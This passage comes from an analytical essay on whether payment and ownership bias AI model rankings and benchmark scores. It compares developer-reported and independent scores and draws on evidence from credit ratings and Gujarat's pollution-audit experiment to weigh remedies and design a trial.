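Ownership can create a conflict even if no developer pays for a test. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in June 2025. Scale runs leaderboards that rank Meta's competitors, and it helps run the Remote Labor Index. A higher ranking for Meta's models could benefit one of Scale's owners.

Credit ratings offer a close parallel. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) looked at the rating agency Moody's between 2001 and 2010, when two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which those two had important holdings more favourably than its competitor Standard and Poor's did. The difference grew with the size and duration of the holding.

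A similar test of Scale could compare how Meta's models rank on Scale's leaderboards with how they rank on others, before and after June 2025. Without such a comparison, Meta's stake is a reason to check Scale's rankings, but not evidence that they favour Meta.

Design Arena, a leaderboard for AI-generated designs, has the same kind of conflict as Arena because its customers include developers whose models it ranks. This conflict involves every developer that pays it, while Scale's involves one owner. A ranker paid by many developers has less reason to favour any one of them, unless some spend much more than others or some ranked developers pay nothing.

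### Developers' scores and an outsider's

If money or self-interest distorted scores badly, developers' published scores for their own models should be higher than those measured by outsiders. Epoch AI made this comparison for eight models on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

| Model | Developer's figure | Epoch's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
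| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% (from a third party) | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and both sets of scores put the models in the same order. Epoch concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. That is reasonable for large exaggerations, but Epoch's standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so its test could miss an exaggeration of 4 points or more. Six of the seven developer-published scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the interval for that average runs from about −0.9 to +3.1, so a small exaggeration is possible but not established.

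The table also allows a rough test of whether Epoch favours its partners. Epoch lists four of the developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) as collaborators. It scored their models an average of 1.25 points lower than the developers did. For the three other developers that published their own scores, Epoch's were an average of 1.0 point lower. These results show no sign of favouritism, but with so few models the test could easily miss a difference of less than about 4 points.

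Epoch chose only the best model it had tested from each developer, and other comparisons are less reassuring. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch measured 55% over 16 runs, a gap it attributes to different test settings. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath for o3-mini, also above Epoch's result, and Epoch said "We lack full insight into their methods", according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Two testers can therefore differ by 10 points or more without dishonesty, so a payment effect of 2 or 3 points would be very hard to find in ordinary published scores.

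### A randomised trial of who pays the auditor

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the effect of auditors' incentives by changing them at random. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants, most of them in textiles.

The law required these plants to submit a pollution audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules already contained several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a certificate, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports. But according to Duflo and colleagues, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors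 were probably not taking all the measurements. Some of the most reputable auditors had cut back on audits because they could not do accurate work at a profit.

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* compares 240 plants that researchers left in this system with 233 that they moved to a new one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned auditors at random |
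| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat checks | None | Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for more accurate auditors in the second year |

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of its plants near the end of the second year. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of plants just below the limit, where the engineers found 19%. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

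The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%, from 29 to roughly 5 in every 100. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. Those plants probably expected the regulator to learn how much they really polluted and act on it. In a separate part of the experiment, the regulator's inspectors visited some plants about twice as often as others. The extra visits had no statistically significant effect on pollution, although the estimated effect was about half as large as that of the new audits.

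The trial tested the new system as a whole, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the central pool. If plants had still chosen their auditors but paid them through a pool, the auditors might have kept trying to please them. Repeat checks alone might have produced much of the improvement. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but it comes from comparing the two years rather than from a separate random assignment.

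J-PAL thinks it is reasonable to expect adapted reforms to produce similar results in other audit markets, but Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. According to 3ie, the non-profit that helped fund the research, Gujarat's regulator acted on the findings in January 2015 by adopting random assignment and repeat checks.

### When bond issuers started to pay

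Bond ratings are closer to AI rankings in that rating agencies publish their judgements for buyers. A bond is a loan that investors make to a company, and its rating indicates how likely the company is to repay. A better rating lets the company borrow at lower interest.

S&P charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began to charge the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this delay to estimate the effect of payment. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978:

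1. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower.
2. After S&P began to charge issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.
3. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, for example because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees.

The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

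Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out causes that would have raised both agencies' ratings, such as a stronger economy. Some other change at S&P in 1974 could still explain the rise, since nobody assigned the new payment system at random. However, most such changes would have affected all of S&P's ratings. The ratings rose only where more money was at stake, which fits a conflict of interest much better.

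The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, still defends the system in which issuers pay. It argues that this system produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that bonds with better ratings defaulted less often even around the 2008 financial crisis. Critics and defenders could both be right, because ratings can distinguish safe bonds from risky ones and still be slightly too generous to good customers. An AI leaderboard could likewise separate strong agents from weak ones while money determined the order of the top three.

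Charging users is not a complete solution either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes evidence that analysts who work for investors favor ratings that suit those investors' positions, though less so when the rated company's investors are sophisticated. A business that has built its products around one AI model might similarly prefer a ranker that confirms its choice. Artificial Analysis, which sells subscriptions to such businesses, could face some of this pressure.

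### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, each plant chose its own auditor, could look for a cheaper or more lenient one, and could switch after a bad report. An auditor who wanted to keep a plant as a client had a reason to please it.

The first part does not apply well to public rankings, because a developer cannot choose who ranks a released model. Anyone can buy access and test it. The developer has more choice over who examines its unreleased models. Under the Illinois law, it also chooses its auditor, an arrangement much closer to Gujarat's old system.

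Developers can choose to quote only their best ranking in advertising, even though they cannot suppress an unflattering ranking of a released model. Suppose four equally good developers appear on five independent leaderboards. Each developer has a 76% chance of leading at least one, so most could truthfully advertise a first place. This can mislead buyers even if no ranker is biased.

Developers can likewise threaten to leave a ranker that sells them other services. Arena earns most of its income this way, and its customers can buy fewer evaluations. Rating agencies also sell other services, and Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes that income as a remaining source of conflict. After the Enron scandal, US law severely restricted the other services that accountants could sell to companies they audited, but no such rule applies to AI rankers.

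Auditors could please every client at once, because a false pollution report for one plant did not lower any other plant's result, but a ranker can move one developer up only by moving another down. General inflation like that found in Gujarat would leave the order of an AI ranking unchanged. The danger is that a ranker will favour the customers that spend most, a pattern Jiang and colleagues found in bond ratings.

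Concern for its reputation may protect a ranker from its funders' influence better than it protected small auditors. The public never saw most of Gujarat's audit reports, whereas thousands of people examine a surprising change on Arena. But rating agencies were famous and also had reputations to protect. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes the argument that no single fee could be worth an agency's reputation, but cites Jiang and colleagues among those who found that the payment system affected ratings.

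### Comparing the remedies

The parts of Gujarat's new system address different problems, and a ranker could adopt some without the others.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | A developer rewarding or punishing one ranker with its fees | Contributors influence who gets the money |
| Assigned evaluators | A developer choosing a lenient evaluator | The body that assigns them may have favourites |
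| Fixed fees | Bargaining over price, and tests too cheap to do properly | An evaluator keeps the fee and does poor work |
| Repeat checks | Large errors and invented results | Small biases look like ordinary variation |

A voluntary pool only partly protects rankers from their funders. Suppose five developers each contribute a fifth of the money, and one withdraws after a ranker gives it a bad result. The developer cannot cut that ranker's grant alone, but its withdrawal shrinks the pool by a fifth, and every ranker's grant may shrink by the same proportion. All the rankers would therefore have a reason to avoid offending contributors. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Duflo and colleagues proposed to finance Gujarat's pool by charging the plants, and the regulator would have treated non-payment as an offence.

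Assigning evaluators at random is easier for released models than for unreleased ones. A fund could draw an evaluator by lot, pay for ordinary access and publish the score without asking the developer. For an unreleased model, the developer would have to give access to whichever evaluator was drawn, which would probably require a law. The Gujarat experiment had more willing auditors than it needed, but few groups are competent to assess the most advanced AI systems, and several of them have ties to the companies that build them.

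A fixed fee should cover the cost of careful work. In Gujarat the fee was almost twice the average market price. For AI agents, a fee per model would be too crude, because one model can cost many times as much to run as another. The fund could pay for computing separately and set a fixed fee for the evaluator's time.

Repeat checks are the easiest remedy to adopt because rankers could start them without changing who pays them. In Gujarat they cost about $180 per plant per year, with one reading in five repeated. They worked well partly because the false reports were so far from the truth. Suppose an AI ranker adds 2 points to a favoured developer's scores, and a score and its repeat typically differ by 5 points by chance. A checker would need about 24 repeats to distinguish an average difference of 2 points from chance. Because detecting a bias this small takes so many repeats, checks should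 concentrate on the largest customers instead of sampling all models equally. The checker would also need to choose its own settings, since repeating a biased test the same way would reproduce the bias.

Random assignment and repeat checks seem the most valuable of these remedies for fixed benchmarks. Paying evaluators through a pool does little if the developer can still choose the evaluator. An assigned evaluator whose work others repeat has less opportunity to help a client, whoever pays. Nobody can assign a substitute for Arena's crowd, so Arena would instead need an audit of its complete records.

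### How to measure the effect

Arena could provide useful evidence without a new experiment. If researchers knew when each developer became a customer and how much it spent, they could copy the bond study, using a ranker that the developer did not pay as the benchmark. If developers rose on Arena relative to the benchmark after they began to pay, and the biggest customers rose most, payment would be a plausible cause. But developers may buy evaluations because they are about to improve their models for Arena's users, and the feedback they buy may help them do so. Either would produce the same pattern without favouritism.

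A randomised trial could separate these explanations. It would use released models and tasks that leave the evaluator some choices, such as which scaffold to use, when to repeat a failed run and how to grade a doubtful answer. For each combination of model and benchmark, the organisers would decide two things at random:

- whether the developer or a central pool pays the evaluator;
- whether the developer chooses the evaluator or the organisers assign one.

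This gives four groups of equal size. Comparing them would separate the effect of payment from the effect of choice, which the Gujarat trial could not do. Every evaluator should work in more than one group, so that differences in evaluators' strictness do not distort the result.

A second team would repeat every evaluation without knowing who had paid for the first. The main outcome would be the first score minus the second. Suppose luck makes this difference vary with a standard deviation σ of 5 points, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a payment effect δ of 2 points. The usual formula gives the number of evaluations needed under each way of paying:

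n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)² = 98

The trial would need about 200 evaluations and 200 repeats. HAL's runs of nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $500 per combination, so the computing would cost around $200,000 at those prices. Today's strongest agents would probably cost more to run, and the evaluators' time would add to the total. Detecting an effect of 1 point would take four times as many evaluations.

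The trial would have to last long enough for evaluators to care about future business, since that is their main reason to be lenient. It should therefore run for at least two rounds, and developers in the relevant groups should be able to replace their evaluators after seeing the results. The organisers should also keep the repeat evaluations secret until the end, as the researchers in Gujarat did at the plants under the old system. Evaluators who expected someone to check their work would probably be more careful than rankers are now, and the trial would then underestimate the effect of payment.
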